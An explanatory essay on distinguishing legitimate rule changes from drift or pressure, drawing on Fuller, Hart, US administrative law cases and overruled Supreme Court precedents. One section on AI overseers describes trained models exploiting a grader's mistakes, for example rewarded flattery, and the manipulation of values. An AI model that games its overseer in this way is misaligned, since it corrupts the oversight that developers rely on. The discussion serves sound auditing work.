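# Telling legitimate rule revision from judgment changed by pressure or corruption

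## What can change when a verdict changes, and five criteria for judging the change

Courts, government agencies, content moderators and AI models all apply rules to individual cases, and all of them sometimes decide the same case differently than before. Often the change is legitimate, because a legislature has amended the law or new facts have come in. Sometimes it happens because someone threatened the rule-makers, or because standards drifted without anyone deciding that they should. Legal philosophers have long asked what separates a proper change of rules from an arbitrary one. AI developers now face a similar question, because they use AI models to judge other models' work, and the judging models change too.

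Suppose that in 2023 a user of a social network writes that a certain herbal supplement stops migraines better than prescription drugs do, and a moderator removes the post. In 2024 someone else posts the same words, and a moderator reviews the post and leaves it up. Each decision, "remove" or "keep", is a verdict. Whoever or whatever gives a verdict is an evaluator, and a different verdict on the same item at a later time is a verdict shift. The first user might well call this shift unfair. Whether she is right depends on what happened between the two verdicts, and the verdicts alone fit at least four explanations.

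### Rule, evidence, evaluator or chance

The company may have rewritten its rule. Suppose that in 2023 moderators had to remove any medical claim without backing from a health authority, and in 2024 only claims likely to lead to serious injury. Then both moderators did their jobs correctly. The written rule here means the text that evaluators are told to apply. It includes internal guidance that users never see, so it can change while the public rulebook stays the same.

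Another possibility is that the rule stayed the same and the evidence changed. In that case, a clinical trial found between the two posts that the supplement works, and a health authority endorsed it, so the claim had support in 2024 that it lacked in 2023.

Drift is a shift in verdicts when neither the written rule nor the evidence has changed. The evaluator has changed instead. A second moderator may read the word "backing" more generously than the first. If the same person judged both times, they may have seen ten thousand miracle-cure claims in between and no longer find this one striking. If the company uses an AI model to moderate, it may have switched to a newer one.

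Chance can look like drift. A tired moderator may remove a borderline post on Monday but keep the same post on Thursday. If an evaluator removes a given post with probability *p* each time, and the occasions are independent, two verdicts on that post will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 48 percent for a post she would remove 60 percent of the time, and still 9.5 percent for one she would remove 95 percent of the time. Re-run noise is the share of verdicts that change when the same evaluator judges the same items again under the same rule. Anyone who wants to measure drift has to allow for this noise first.

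In practice the four sources overlap. When a supervisor tells moderators at a meeting to go easier on wellness posts, nobody has edited the rule's text, but the moderators haven't exactly drifted on their own either. The sources are still worth distinguishing because each calls for a different check. Asking the same evaluator twice exposes chance. A replay, which means judging the same stored items with an old and a new evaluator or under an old and a new rule, helps separate a change in the evaluator from a change in the rule's text.

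Knowing the source of a change isn't enough to tell whether it was legitimate. A company can rewrite its rule because the supplement's maker bribed an executive, and a moderator's judgment can drift for the better because she took a course in pharmacology.

### The five criteria

The first candidate test is advance documentation, which requires an authorized person to record and date the new rule before any evaluator applies it. Such an entry is a documented rule change. The company passes if it enters the narrower medical rule in its policy log on 1 March and moderators start using it on 2 March. It fails if moderators start leaving supplement posts up in January and an employee writes the rule permitting them in April, after a journalist has asked.

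The next criterion is that whoever changes the rule states their reasons. Explaining that most of the posts removed last year were harmless would be enough, but publishing a new text without comment would not. The obvious weakness is that the stated reason may not be the real one, and a well-worded pretext passes this test as easily as an honest explanation.

Prospective application means applying a new rule only to conduct that comes after its announcement. A company that bans supplement advice in June and removes advice posted from then on meets the criterion, while one that suspends accounts in June for posts that its rules allowed in May does not. A company that loosens its rule and restores old posts also applies the new rule to past conduct, but it punishes nobody for having relied on the earlier rule, and most people object to retroactive rules because of the punishment.

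Proper authority depends on who made the change. If the company's procedures give its policy team power over medical rules, a rule that the team approves has proper authority, but a regional sales manager's instruction to leave a big advertiser's posts alone does not, even if the instruction is sensible.

The last criterion is response to evidence rather than pressure. Pressure is a threat or inducement that gives a rule-maker a motive to change a rule without bearing on whether the new rule is better. A company responds to evidence if it relaxes its rule because a trial showed that the supplement works, and to pressure if it does so because the manufacturer threatened to pull its advertising. This criterion is the most awkward of the five to apply, because the company could adopt the same text on the same day with the same memo attached in either case, and an outsider has to infer a cause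 that the documents may not reveal. The same event can also provide both pressure and evidence. A boycott threatens revenue, and it may also be evidence of how badly the company's rule treats people.

### King Rex and the rules of change

Much of this list goes back to *The Morality of Law* (1964), by the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. Its second chapter opens with an allegory about Rex, a king who sets out to be a great lawgiver and fails in eight ways, which the blog post *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists. Rex fails to make any rules at all, so he must decide every issue ad hoc. He does not make his rules available to the people who must obey them. He abuses retroactive legislation. His rules are unintelligible, contradict each other, or demand what nobody can do. He changes them so often that his subjects cannot guide their actions by them, and he does not administer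 them as announced. Fuller's eight requirements for law are the opposites of these failures, and four of them bear directly on changes of verdict: publication, prospectivity, constancy, and congruence between rule and practice.

Harmon's *Declaring Law* (2025) explains that Fuller saw law as a reciprocal enterprise between lawgiver and governed. Rules let people steer their own conduct. In Fuller's view, judging someone by a rule that was secret, or that did not exist when she acted, is an affront to her dignity as a responsible agent because it shows indifference to her ability to decide for herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces an older worry to John Locke, who in 1689 contrasted standing, published laws with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees", the commands of a ruler who works things out as he goes along. The same entry cites Aristotle's observation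 that legislators deliberate at length while courts must decide at short notice, which is a decent argument for writing rules before cases arise.

Fuller's requirements match the five criteria only loosely. Publication is a stricter requirement than advance documentation, because a dated memo in a locked drawer would document a rule change without helping Rex's subjects. Prospectivity is almost the same in both. Harmon adopts the legal scholar David Luban's version, in which the law may not declare past behaviour unlawful if it was lawful at the time, but this still allows old posts to be restored.

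Drift violates the requirement of congruence because practice changes while the text stays the same, which surprises anyone who relies on the text. Fuller also held, in a passage from the revised edition highlighted by the blogger DBx (2021), that a government must respect the expectations its past conduct has created where no announced rule applied. If moderators have left supplement posts alone for five years under a rulebook that doesn't mention them, users have a practice to rely on, and a sudden wave of removals is a change even though there is no text to compare it with.

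None of the five criteria covers constancy, because each applies to a single change. A company could amend its medical rule every Monday, each time with a dated entry, an honest reason, the right signature and no retroactive effect, and by the end of the year its users would be as confused as Rex's subjects.

None of Fuller's eight requirements obliges a lawgiver to give reasons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron classes the eight as formal principles and thinks a second list, of procedural principles, should stand next to them. His examples are people in detention who want a hearing where they can put their case and confront the evidence against them. The demand for stated reasons fits better on the second list, since it is hard to argue against a decision without knowing what it rests on.

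The criterion of proper authority comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, Fuller's great opponent. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart imagines a community that has rules about conduct but no rules about rules. It cannot change its rules deliberately. They change only by slow growth, as optional habits become duties, or by decay, when deviations once treated severely are "first tolerated and then pass unnoticed". Hart's remedy is to add "rules of change". The simplest kind gives a person or body the power to introduce new rules and eliminate old ones, and more elaborate kinds also set the procedure. The community can then check whether the right people made a new rule in the right way.

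Hart's picture of decay fairly describes drift. He considers the process defective because it is slow and leaves no room for deliberate adaptation, but he doesn't claim that its results are bad. Many people have admired law that grows without a legislator. The economist Friedrich Hayek preferred the gradual development of the common law to statutes, and Aristotle thought customary law safer than written law. So the absence of a documented rule change is a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that something went wrong.

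Authority alone also does little to show that a change is legitimate. In Hart's imaginary kingdom, whatever King Rex I enacts is law. Fuller's King Rex has full authority too, but he still fails to make law. Pomona College's course page *Fuller on Law and Morality* (2022) gives an American example: if the test for law is that majorities in Congress passed a bill and the President signed it, the bill's content has no bearing on whether it passes the test.

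Hart objected that Fuller's eight requirements were rules of efficiency with no moral content. As Harmon recounts, he remarked that rules for effective poisoning could satisfy them just as well. Whether or not the objection succeeds against Fuller, it applies to the first four criteria here. They protect people from surprise and from changes made without authority, but a company could document, explain, announce in advance and properly authorise a terrible rule. Only the fifth concerns whether the rule-maker's reasons had anything to do with the rule's merits, and even a sincere response to evidence can end in a mistake.

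### AI overseers and their snapshots

An AI overseer is an AI model whose verdicts people use to supervise, grade or train other AI systems. In a simple arrangement, a developer gives the overseer a written rule, such as "score this answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy", and an answer from a second model, and the overseer returns a score. The developer repeats this many thousands of times and adjusts the second model to produce more of whatever scored well. If the overseer begins to give flattering answers two extra points, the second model becomes more flattering, and there may be no aggrieved user to complain about it.

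Overseers change for mundane reasons, such as when developers train them further, replace them with newer models or reword their instructions. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers fixed by training, and a developer can save a copy of those numbers, called a snapshot, and run it again years later. Nobody can bring back a human moderator as she was in 2023 to judge posts from 2024, but a developer can do roughly that with a model, using a snapshot and a record of the instructions and settings that went with it.

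Where the older and newer versions disagree, the newer one may be wrong, even though it draws on more experience. Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, sees no reason to expect human values to be exempt from two kinds of failure found in machine-learning systems. These systems often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, and they fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has searched out because they produce errors. An AI system that sincerely tried to help people might put them in situations so new that their moral sense gives more or less random answers. It might also, while trying to work out what they want, hit upon arguments that are wrong and extremely persuasive. Deliberate manipulation is worse, because the manipulator can easily measure success by whether the target adopts the value. The defender has no such measure, since it is unclear how to tell manipulation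 from useful information.

One reply is that people can reason explicitly, notice when a situation is unfamiliar, and check their intuitions against their arguments. Dai grants that this helps, but intuition and argument can err in the same direction, as they do in motivated reasoning, and a defence that works against other people may fail against a much stronger persuader. A harder objection is that values have no outside standard, so it makes little sense to call a changed value system mistaken. One possible answer is that the standard is what people would endorse after reflection in good conditions, though that is hard to observe. The objection is weaker when an evaluator applies a definite rule to checkable facts, and stronger when the rule consists of a word like "harmful".

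Dai's argument takes its premise from machine learning, so it applies fairly easily to AI overseers. An overseer grades systems that are trained to earn high grades, and this training is in effect a continual search for the overseer's mistakes. Reading a misleading answer does not by itself change the overseer's weights, but training its successor on such answers, or on the grades they received, can change the successor's weights. The general term for this is corruption of judgment, meaning a change in how an evaluator judges that is caused by something other than reasons or evidence.

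Freezing the overseer and treating the snapshot as the standard would preserve its mistakes along with its virtues. Dai makes the parallel point that shutting people off from all outside argument would protect them from manipulation but greatly hinder their moral development. Fuller, in the first chapter of *The Morality of Law*, called the balance between "supporting structure and adaptive fluidity" a pervasive problem of social design. Exposure also sometimes improves judgment in ways that are hard to write down as evidence. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, took up an offer to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. He presumably knew beforehand that it was very unpleasant, so an auditor who accepted only new propositions as grounds for a new verdict would have to class his change of mind as corruption, and that seems wrong.

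If a snapshot of an overseer gives an answer 4 out of 10 and the current version gives it 7, the newer version may have followed a correct proof that the older one misread. It may also have started to favor confident prose, the developer may have changed the scoring rule, or either version's score for that answer may vary from 4 to 7 between runs. The three-point gap doesn't show which of these happened or which version is right. Agreement between versions is no more reliable, since both can share a blind spot. An auditor needs to know what changed between the versions and why, and a log of documented rule changes can help with that.

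## United States agencies that change their position

US federal agencies write rules, apply them to particular companies and people, and often reverse themselves, especially after a new president takes office. People harmed by a reversal can usually challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires judges to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Act has no separate standard for changes of policy, so judges have had to work out when a change is arbitrary. The Supreme Court now calls the resulting test the change-in-position doctrine, and it is probably the most developed legal test of a rule revision.

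### One swear word on live television

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), which concerned swearing at awards shows. Federal law bans indecent language on broadcast radio and television, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban during the day and evening. For about 25 years the FCC treated swearing for emphasis more leniently than literal descriptions of sex or excretion, so a broadcaster was unlikely to be penalized if a guest swore once out of joy or annoyance.

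The singer Bono used a swear word for emphasis on NBC's broadcast of the Golden Globe Awards. Staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) cleared the broadcast, but in March 2004 the commissioners overruled them, deciding that any use of the word has a sexual connotation. They admitted that earlier FCC decisions would have allowed the broadcast, so they did not fine NBC, but they declared those decisions "no longer good law". In 2006 they also found two Fox broadcasts from 2002 and 2003 indecent, again without a fine.

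Fox won in the federal appeals court in New York. Under that court's precedents, an agency that reversed itself had to explain why its original reasons were no longer decisive and why the new rule served the statute at least as well as the old one. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four, and Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion required less. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position, so it cannot abandon a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in force. The new policy must be permissible under the statute and have good reasons behind it. The agency must also believe that the new policy is better, and Scalia thought a conscious change of course was adequate evidence of that belief. It does not have to convince a court that its case for the new policy is stronger than its earlier case for the old one.

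This last inference is generous. An agency that gives in to a threat also changes course consciously.

The majority also required little evidence. The FCC had no study showing that a single swear word harms children, and Scalia reasonably replied that nobody could run a controlled experiment in which some children are deliberately exposed to indecent broadcasts. But the FCC also predicted that an exemption for single words would encourage broadcasters to air them one at a time, all day long. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the exemption had existed for 25 years. If broadcasters had exploited it, the FCC should have been able to find examples, and it cited none. Breyer's argument is stronger because it is much easier to count swear words on television than to measure their effect on children.

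### When an agency owes a fuller explanation

Scalia accepted that an agency must sometimes explain a new policy more fully than it would if it were writing on a blank slate, such as when the policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one, or when people may have relied heavily on the old policy. In his view, the agency owes the extra explanation because it would otherwise be ignoring something relevant, not merely because it changed its policy.

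In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal of a car-safety rule because the agency had ignored its earlier findings. The federal car-safety agency had required airbags or automatic seatbelts after finding that they saved lives, then repealed the requirement after a change of administration. As Justice Anthony Kennedy recounted in his separate opinion in *Fox*, not one sentence of the agency's statement supporting the repeal discussed the benefits of airbags. The new officials were free to reach a different conclusion, but they had to address their predecessors' findings.

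*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) concerned reliance on an agency's earlier position. The Labor Department had long treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealers had set the advisers' pay on that basis. When the department reversed itself with hardly any explanation, the Supreme Court refused to defer to the new regulation.

Reliance can also affect how an agency changes a policy. *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned the end of DACA, a program that deferred deportation for people brought to the country as children. Reed Shaw, policy counsel at Governing for Impact, explains in *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* (Notice & Comment) that the Court assumed for the sake of argument that the program was unlawful but still faulted the department for not considering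 a phase-out.

A new secretary of the department also wrote a memorandum with further reasons months after the original decision, but the Court declined to consider them. An agency has to defend a decision on the reasons it gave at the time or make a new decision. This principle dates from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), and Breyer invoked it in *Fox*. The government's lawyer had argued that the statute bans "any" indecent language and so leaves no room for an exemption. Breyer refused to weigh the argument because it came from the lawyer rather than the FCC. The bar on late reasons does for explanations roughly what advance documentation does for rules. It stops an agency from searching for a better explanation once it is in court, though it cannot show that the original explanation was true.

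Breyer wanted to require more than Scalia's exceptions did. He thought an agency that changes a rule must answer the question "Why did you change?" He gave the example of an official who has to decide which side of the road people should drive on. The official might rationally make the first choice by flipping a coin, but using a coin flip to move everyone to the other side 25 years later would be ridiculous.

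The example is good, but it doesn't separate the two justices as well as Breyer may have hoped. A whole country of drivers would have relied heavily on the old rule, so Scalia's test would also require a fuller explanation for the switch. The justices differ over cases where nobody has relied much on the old policy and no facts have changed. Even in those cases, Breyer conceded that an agency's final answer may sometimes be that it now weighs the same considerations differently, but he objected that the FCC had not said even that. For decades the FCC had tied its lenient policy to its reading of a 1978 Supreme Court decision on the constitutional protection of free speech. By Breyer's count, it used 28 words to explain why it had dropped that reading.

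Kennedy, whose vote decided the case, agreed with Breyer that an agency must explain why it now rejects the considerations behind its earlier policy. He still voted for the FCC because its old policy had rested on its reading of a court decision, not on factual findings like those in *State Farm*. So five justices supported a somewhat more demanding principle than Scalia's opinion alone suggests.

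### Pressure from Congress

In a part of his opinion that only three other justices joined, Scalia wrote that "significant political pressure from Congress" had spurred the new policy, and he gave the dates. On 28 January 2004, a House subcommittee held a hearing at which members called on the FCC to reverse its staff's ruling on Bono. On 11 February, the same subcommittee questioned all five commissioners about weak enforcement at a hearing on a bill to raise the fines for indecency. The commissioners adopted the new policy on 3 March.

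Scalia did not think pressure from Congress counted against the FCC's stricter enforcement policy. Breyer, who dissented, argued that it was more important for courts to insist on real reasons because the FCC is an independent agency, whose members the President cannot simply dismiss. Congress had given commissioners fixed terms partly so that broadcast regulation would not bend too easily to politics, and the law did not let them make policy "for purely political reasons". Scalia answered that independent agencies are sheltered from the President but not from politics, and that in practice they have become more subservient to Congress. Justice John Paul Stevens, another dissenter, had described the FCC as an agent of Congress. Scalia replied that, if so, Congress's wish for stricter enforcement would seem to be an adequate explanation in itself. Stevens thought it remarkable to treat the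 complaints of a few subcommittee members as the wishes of Congress.

According to Bell, in *FCC v. Fox*, the legal community had largely understood *State Farm* to mean that agencies should rely on expertise and factual findings, not on political reasons.

The hearings are hard to classify as either evidence or pressure. The FCC defines indecency partly by "contemporary community standards", and elected representatives know something about what their communities find offensive, so their complaints were partly evidence. But congressional committees also oversee the FCC and influence its budget, which gives commissioners a motive to agree whatever the public thinks. Congress can impose a stricter rule by statute, but that requires a majority in both chambers, which a subcommittee hearing does not. The new policy came three weeks after the second hearing, which makes it plausible that pressure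 mattered. The timing doesn't show whether the commissioners had also come to believe in the policy, and the majority's test didn't require courts to determine that.

### Old conduct under a new rule

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), Justice Scalia noted that the FCC's decision not to fine anyone ruled out any complaint that it was arbitrarily punishing broadcasters without notice. Courts deal with retroactive punishment largely through separate rules. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), the health department had reissued a rule on Medicare payments and applied it to costs from several years earlier to recover money from hospitals. The Court held that an agency may not make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given it that power.

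The swearing dispute returned to the Court in 2012, in a second *FCC v. Fox* decision. This time the Court ruled for the broadcasters, because when they aired the programs they had no fair notice that a fleeting word or image could count as indecent. Fox was not fined, but the finding against it could still have hurt the company later, for example when it applied to renew a license. The FCC had given adequate reasons for its new policy, but it could not apply that policy to broadcasts from 2002 and 2003. A rule change can therefore meet the criterion of stated reasons and still fail the criterion of prospective application.

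Unless a statute says otherwise, agencies can avoid some of this by developing a standard through individual cases instead of writing a general rule first. A party may then learn exactly what the standard is from the decision against it.

### A million rejected vaping products

Under a 2009 statute, a company may not sell a new tobacco product until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency must weigh smokers who might quit against non-smokers who might start. In 2016 it extended the requirement to e-cigarettes, and a court eventually set 9 September 2020 as the deadline for applications. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. The FDA began rejecting applications for flavored e-cigarettes in August 2021, and by its own estimate the first wave of denials covered about 1.2 million products. It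 did not adopt its final rule on what an application must contain until October 2021.

Two makers of flavored liquids, Triton and Vapetasia, sued the FDA, complaining that it had told applicants one thing and then done another. A federal appeals court agreed that the agency had pulled a "surprise switch". The case then went to the U.S. Supreme Court as *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025).

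Justice Samuel Alito, writing for a unanimous Court, divided the doctrine into two questions. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it was aware of the change and gave good reasons for the new policy, with due attention to serious reliance interests. The companies alleged four such changes.

| Subject | What the FDA had told applicants | What it did in 2021 | Outcome in the Supreme Court |
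|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific evidence | No specific type of study was necessary, but other evidence had to be sound | Rejected applications that had neither a randomized trial, nor a study following the same people over time, nor other evidence it considered robust | No change |
| Comparisons | Applicants could choose which products to compare theirs with, if they justified the choice | Required a comparison between sweet or fruity products and tobacco-flavored ones | No change, because the requirement followed naturally from earlier guidance |
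| Type of device | Enforcement would concentrate on flavored cartridges and on products likely to attract minors | Rejected flavored liquids for refillable devices as well | No change, and good reasons even if there had been one |
| Marketing plans | Plans for keeping products away from minors were "critical" | Did not evaluate the plans, "for the sake of efficiency" | The FDA did not contest the error; the appeals court must reconsider whether it was harmless |

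The FDA won on scientific evidence largely because it had promised so little. Alito described an agency "feeling its way toward a final stance" in long documents that contained hardly any firm commitments. He allowed that applicants may have been left expecting a more lenient standard. But the FDA had warned them that evidence other than trials would have to be rigorous and relevant to the particular product, and it rejected these applications for not meeting that requirement. The guidance had never committed the agency to anything more lenient, so the rejections did not abandon an earlier position.

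Both companies' applications might well have failed even under a lenient reading of the guidance. Their main evidence was a review of published studies, a type of evidence that the FDA had already called less robust, and the review found too little evidence to tell whether flavors help smokers quit. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which about 83 percent of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit, but the FDA found that the survey had too little to do with Vapetasia's own products.

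Still, asking the two questions in this order gives agencies a reason to be vague. An agency that commits itself to a clear rule has to acknowledge and explain any departure from it, as the FCC did, but one that says only that it will consider other evidence if it is good enough can become much stricter about what is good enough, and a court may never reach the second question. The FDA's clearest statement to applicants was that marketing plans were critical, and that was the only point on which its denials remained in doubt. This seriously limits the doctrine as a model for detecting drift, because when the written rule is a phrase like "robust and reliable", the threshold for a favorable decision can move a long way while the text stays the same.

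The Court's approach can be defended. In a short concurrence, Justice Sonia Sotomayor said she thought the FDA had reasonably left applicants some flexibility about the form of their evidence, and that the statute had always required proof that benefits outweighed risks. She rejected the view that the agency was still working out its position. The FDA also had no duty to specify in advance which comparisons it wanted. If courts held agencies to every hopeful reading of informal advice, agencies might stop giving any. The Court did not decide whether the doctrine covers departures from nonbinding guidance, and only assumed that it does because neither side had argued otherwise.

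The dispute over marketing plans raised a different question, whether a faulty process matters if the result would have been the same. The FDA argued that it had later read very similar plans from other companies and rejected those applications too. This resembles replaying the decision with similar plans in place of the originals. Alito was cautious about this argument because the FDA had not identified any earlier case in which the Court excused a legal error based on what the agency decided afterwards. He also thought the appeals court had gone too far in the other direction by excusing errors only when the law would have forced the agency to reach the same result. The justices sent the question back without fully answering it.

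### The doctrine after the vaping case

Wildermuth (2026), in *The Brave New World of Administrative Law*, writes that the vaping decision "named a new doctrine" for agencies that reverse course. Shaw treats it as an old doctrine with a new label, which is closer to how Alito presented it. Wildermuth also writes that the Court increasingly bases its reading of the Administrative Procedure Act on the statute's text and on cases from the years around its passage. The text does not mention awareness or reliance, so those parts of the test may be less secure than the recent unanimous decision suggests.

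One lower court has limited an agency's duty to explain why it changed its reading of a law. In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent*, immigrant groups challenged an agreement under which the tax authority could give immigration officers the addresses of undocumented taxpayers. They argued, among other things, that the tax authority had not adequately explained why its view of the law had changed. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the statute unambiguously permitted the sharing of addresses. Since *Loper Bright*, a 2024 decision, courts have generally decided the meaning of unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies. The judges reasoned that once a court has found the new reading correct, sending the case back for a better explanation would be "a useless formality".

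According to Notice & Comment, the decision leaves the doctrine intact wherever an agency has real discretion, for example in deciding what workplace safety standards are "reasonably necessary or appropriate". Shaw has a stake in this reading, since his organization writes about the doctrine and he recommends it to litigants, but the distinction is sensible. An evaluator's reasons for changing its verdict matter most where the standard leaves room for judgment, and less where a question has a right answer that someone independent can find.

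### Behind the stated reasons

An agency can meet every requirement in *Fox* with an explanation unrelated to why it acted. The Supreme Court confronted this problem in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to put a citizenship question back on the 2020 census form that goes to every household. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Census case*, his only stated reason was that the data would help enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Officially, he was responding to a Justice Department request, but documents and testimony showed that he had wanted the question since early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

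According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Supreme Court found Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's rationale for the census citizenship question reasonable and reasonably explained, but contrived. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote that courts reviewing agencies need "genuine justifications" and that "[a]ccepting contrived reasons would defeat the purpose of the enterprise". The vote on this point was five to four, with Justice Samuel Alito among the dissenters. WRAL's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question on Census in Doubt* quotes him denying that judges have any authority to ask whether Ross's stated reasons were "his only reasons or his real reasons".

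Besides deference to the executive, there is a practical argument for Alito's position. Officials often have several motives at once, and an inquiry into all of them could stall almost any decision. But if courts could never examine motives, an agency could meet its duty to give reasons by offering plausible ones that weren't its real ones. As a compromise, the Court presumes that agencies act properly and looks behind their explanations only after a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Challengers rarely have the internal documents they would need to make that showing.

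The vaping companies had some evidence against the FDA. On 9 July 2021, while their applications were pending, FDA officials wrote an internal memorandum calling the lack of a randomized trial or long-running study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to a denial. A second memorandum, on 17 August, said reviewers would also consider other kinds of study. The FDA withdrew the second memorandum on 25 August, shortly before it rejected the companies' products. Alito acknowledged that the withdrawal might have revived the stricter standard, or been a pretext to hide it. The FDA told the Court that neither memorandum had played any role in its review. The justices accepted this, although the companies had pointed out that the agency kept rejecting every application for a flavored product until well after it had rejected theirs.

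## Courts that overrule their own precedents after the judges change

Since 1868, the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution has forbidden states to take away anyone's "liberty" without due process of law. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court held that this liberty includes a right to end a pregnancy until the fetus can survive outside the womb. In *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), five justices held that it includes no such right. The amendment's text had not changed between the two decisions, but every justice who decided *Roe* had left the Court.

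A new administration can openly say it prefers a different policy, but judges claim to be reading the law, which isn't supposed to depend on who reads it. Courts therefore follow the doctrine of stare decisis, Latin for standing by what has been decided. It protects people who relied on earlier rulings and gives new judges a reason to respect the work of old ones. The doctrine is weakest in constitutional cases, because Congress can't correct a constitutional ruling by passing a statute, and amendments are very hard to pass.

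For a lower court, the Supreme Court's precedents are in effect part of the written rule. The Supreme Court can rewrite that part, and it does so in the same opinion that decides a case.

### Similar lists, opposite results

*Roe* survived its most serious challenge before *Dobbs* in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992). Justices Sandra Day O'Connor, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter wrote the controlling opinion. They kept the right to an abortion before viability but replaced *Roe*'s detailed timetable with a test that barred states from placing an "undue burden" on a woman's choice. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, they hinted that some of them might not have joined *Roe* in 1973 and that precedent decided the matter for them. So they mostly asked what had happened to *Roe* since then. Justice Samuel Alito's majority opinion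 in *Dobbs* put much more weight on whether *Roe* had been rightly decided in the first place.

| Consideration | *Casey* (1992) | *Dobbs* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of reasoning | Some authors had reservations about *Roe*, but these did not justify overruling it | *Roe* had no basis in the Constitution's text, in history or in precedent |
| Workability | *Roe* was workable | *Casey*'s "undue burden" test was not |
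| Changed facts | None that undermined *Roe* | Not required if a decision was badly wrong from the start |
| Effect on other law | Later doctrine had not left *Roe* behind | Abortion rulings had distorted unrelated rules, such as those on who may sue |
| Reliance | A generation of women had relied on *Roe* | Only concrete reliance counts, such as reliance on property or contract rights, and there was none |

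The headings are similar, but the justices often asked different questions under them. On workability, the 1992 justices were judging *Roe*, while Alito was judging the test they had put in its place. He had decent evidence against that test. In *Casey*, Justice John Paul Stevens applied it to Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period and reached the opposite result from the three justices who had devised it. Appeals courts later disagreed about parental notification and about how much extra travel to a clinic was too much. If judges keep disagreeing when they apply the same test to similar laws, the test is probably too vague, and an outsider can check for such disagreement without taking a side on abortion.

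But a vague test could be a reason to write a clearer one. Chief Justice John Roberts would have dropped the viability line, upheld Mississippi's ban on most abortions after 15 weeks, and left open whether the Constitution protects any right to abortion. Alito needed the other factors to justify holding that it does not.

The two sides agreed about reliance more than the results suggest. The 1992 justices conceded that people could adjust their family planning almost immediately if a state banned abortion. But they thought women had relied on *Roe* more broadly, by organizing their relationships and careers around the ability to control whether they had children. Alito replied that courts are poorly equipped to assess such a claim. He may be right, but an effect can be large even if a court can't measure it.

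The quality of *Roe*'s reasoning mattered most in 2022. Alito argued that *Roe* barely mentioned the state of the law in 1868, when three-quarters of the states made abortion a crime at any stage. He also pointed out that viability depends on hospital equipment. Viability came at roughly 28 weeks in 1973 and 23 or 24 weeks by 2022, and he saw no reason why a state's interest in an identical fetus should begin at a different time.

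A judge who thinks that unwritten rights need deep historical roots will think the missing history badly undermines the precedent. The dissenters thought it did much less damage, because in their view the meaning of liberty also grows through later history and precedent. This factor therefore partly measures how much the new judges' method of interpretation differs from the old judges', and it is the factor that a change of judges is most likely to affect.

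### "Only the personnel of this Court did"

The complaint that a precedent fell because the judges changed is older than *Dobbs*. In *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that a jury choosing between a death sentence and prison could not hear evidence about the murder's emotional effect on the victim's family. In 1989 it extended the ban to prosecutors' arguments, again by five to four. In *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), six justices overruled both decisions.

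Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent in *Payne v. Tennessee*, the 1991 case that overruled *Booth v. Maryland*, begins, "Power, not reason, is the new currency of this Court's decisionmaking." He wrote that neither the law nor the facts behind *Booth* had changed in four years, and that "only the personnel of this Court did."

The votes support his claim. Seven justices took part in both *Booth* and *Payne*, and each took the same side both times. Two members of the *Booth* majority had retired, and their successors, Kennedy and Souter, voted to overrule it. Precedent did hold at first, because in 1989 Justice Byron White voted to follow *Booth*, even though he had dissented in 1987 and his vote would have been enough to overrule it.

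Marshall thought the Court needed a "special justification" for overruling a precedent, such as a later legal development, newly discovered facts, or proof that the old ruling had made the law incoherent. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, said that lower courts had failed to apply the *Booth* rule consistently. Marshall checked the three sources Rehnquist cited, which gave little support for that claim. One concerned a disagreement that the 1989 decision had already settled, another did not mention inconsistency in the lower courts, and the third was a single divided decision from Ohio.

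Rehnquist also treated the two precedents as weaker because they had been decided by one vote over "spirited dissents". Marshall replied that scores of other rulings fit that description. If close votes weaken a precedent, he argued, states have a reason to defy it and wait for new judges. Tennessee's supreme court had already called the *Booth* rule an affront to civilized people, and Marshall thought that court had simply declined to follow the rule.

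In reply to the accusation, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that a court would be putting power first if it kept a badly reasoned decision only because "it once attracted five votes". He added that *Booth* had itself upset a long-settled practice. Souter, more cautiously, accepted that the Court needed a special justification to overrule *Booth*. He found one in the difficulty of applying the decision, because jurors often learn about the victim's life during the trial, before sentencing begins.

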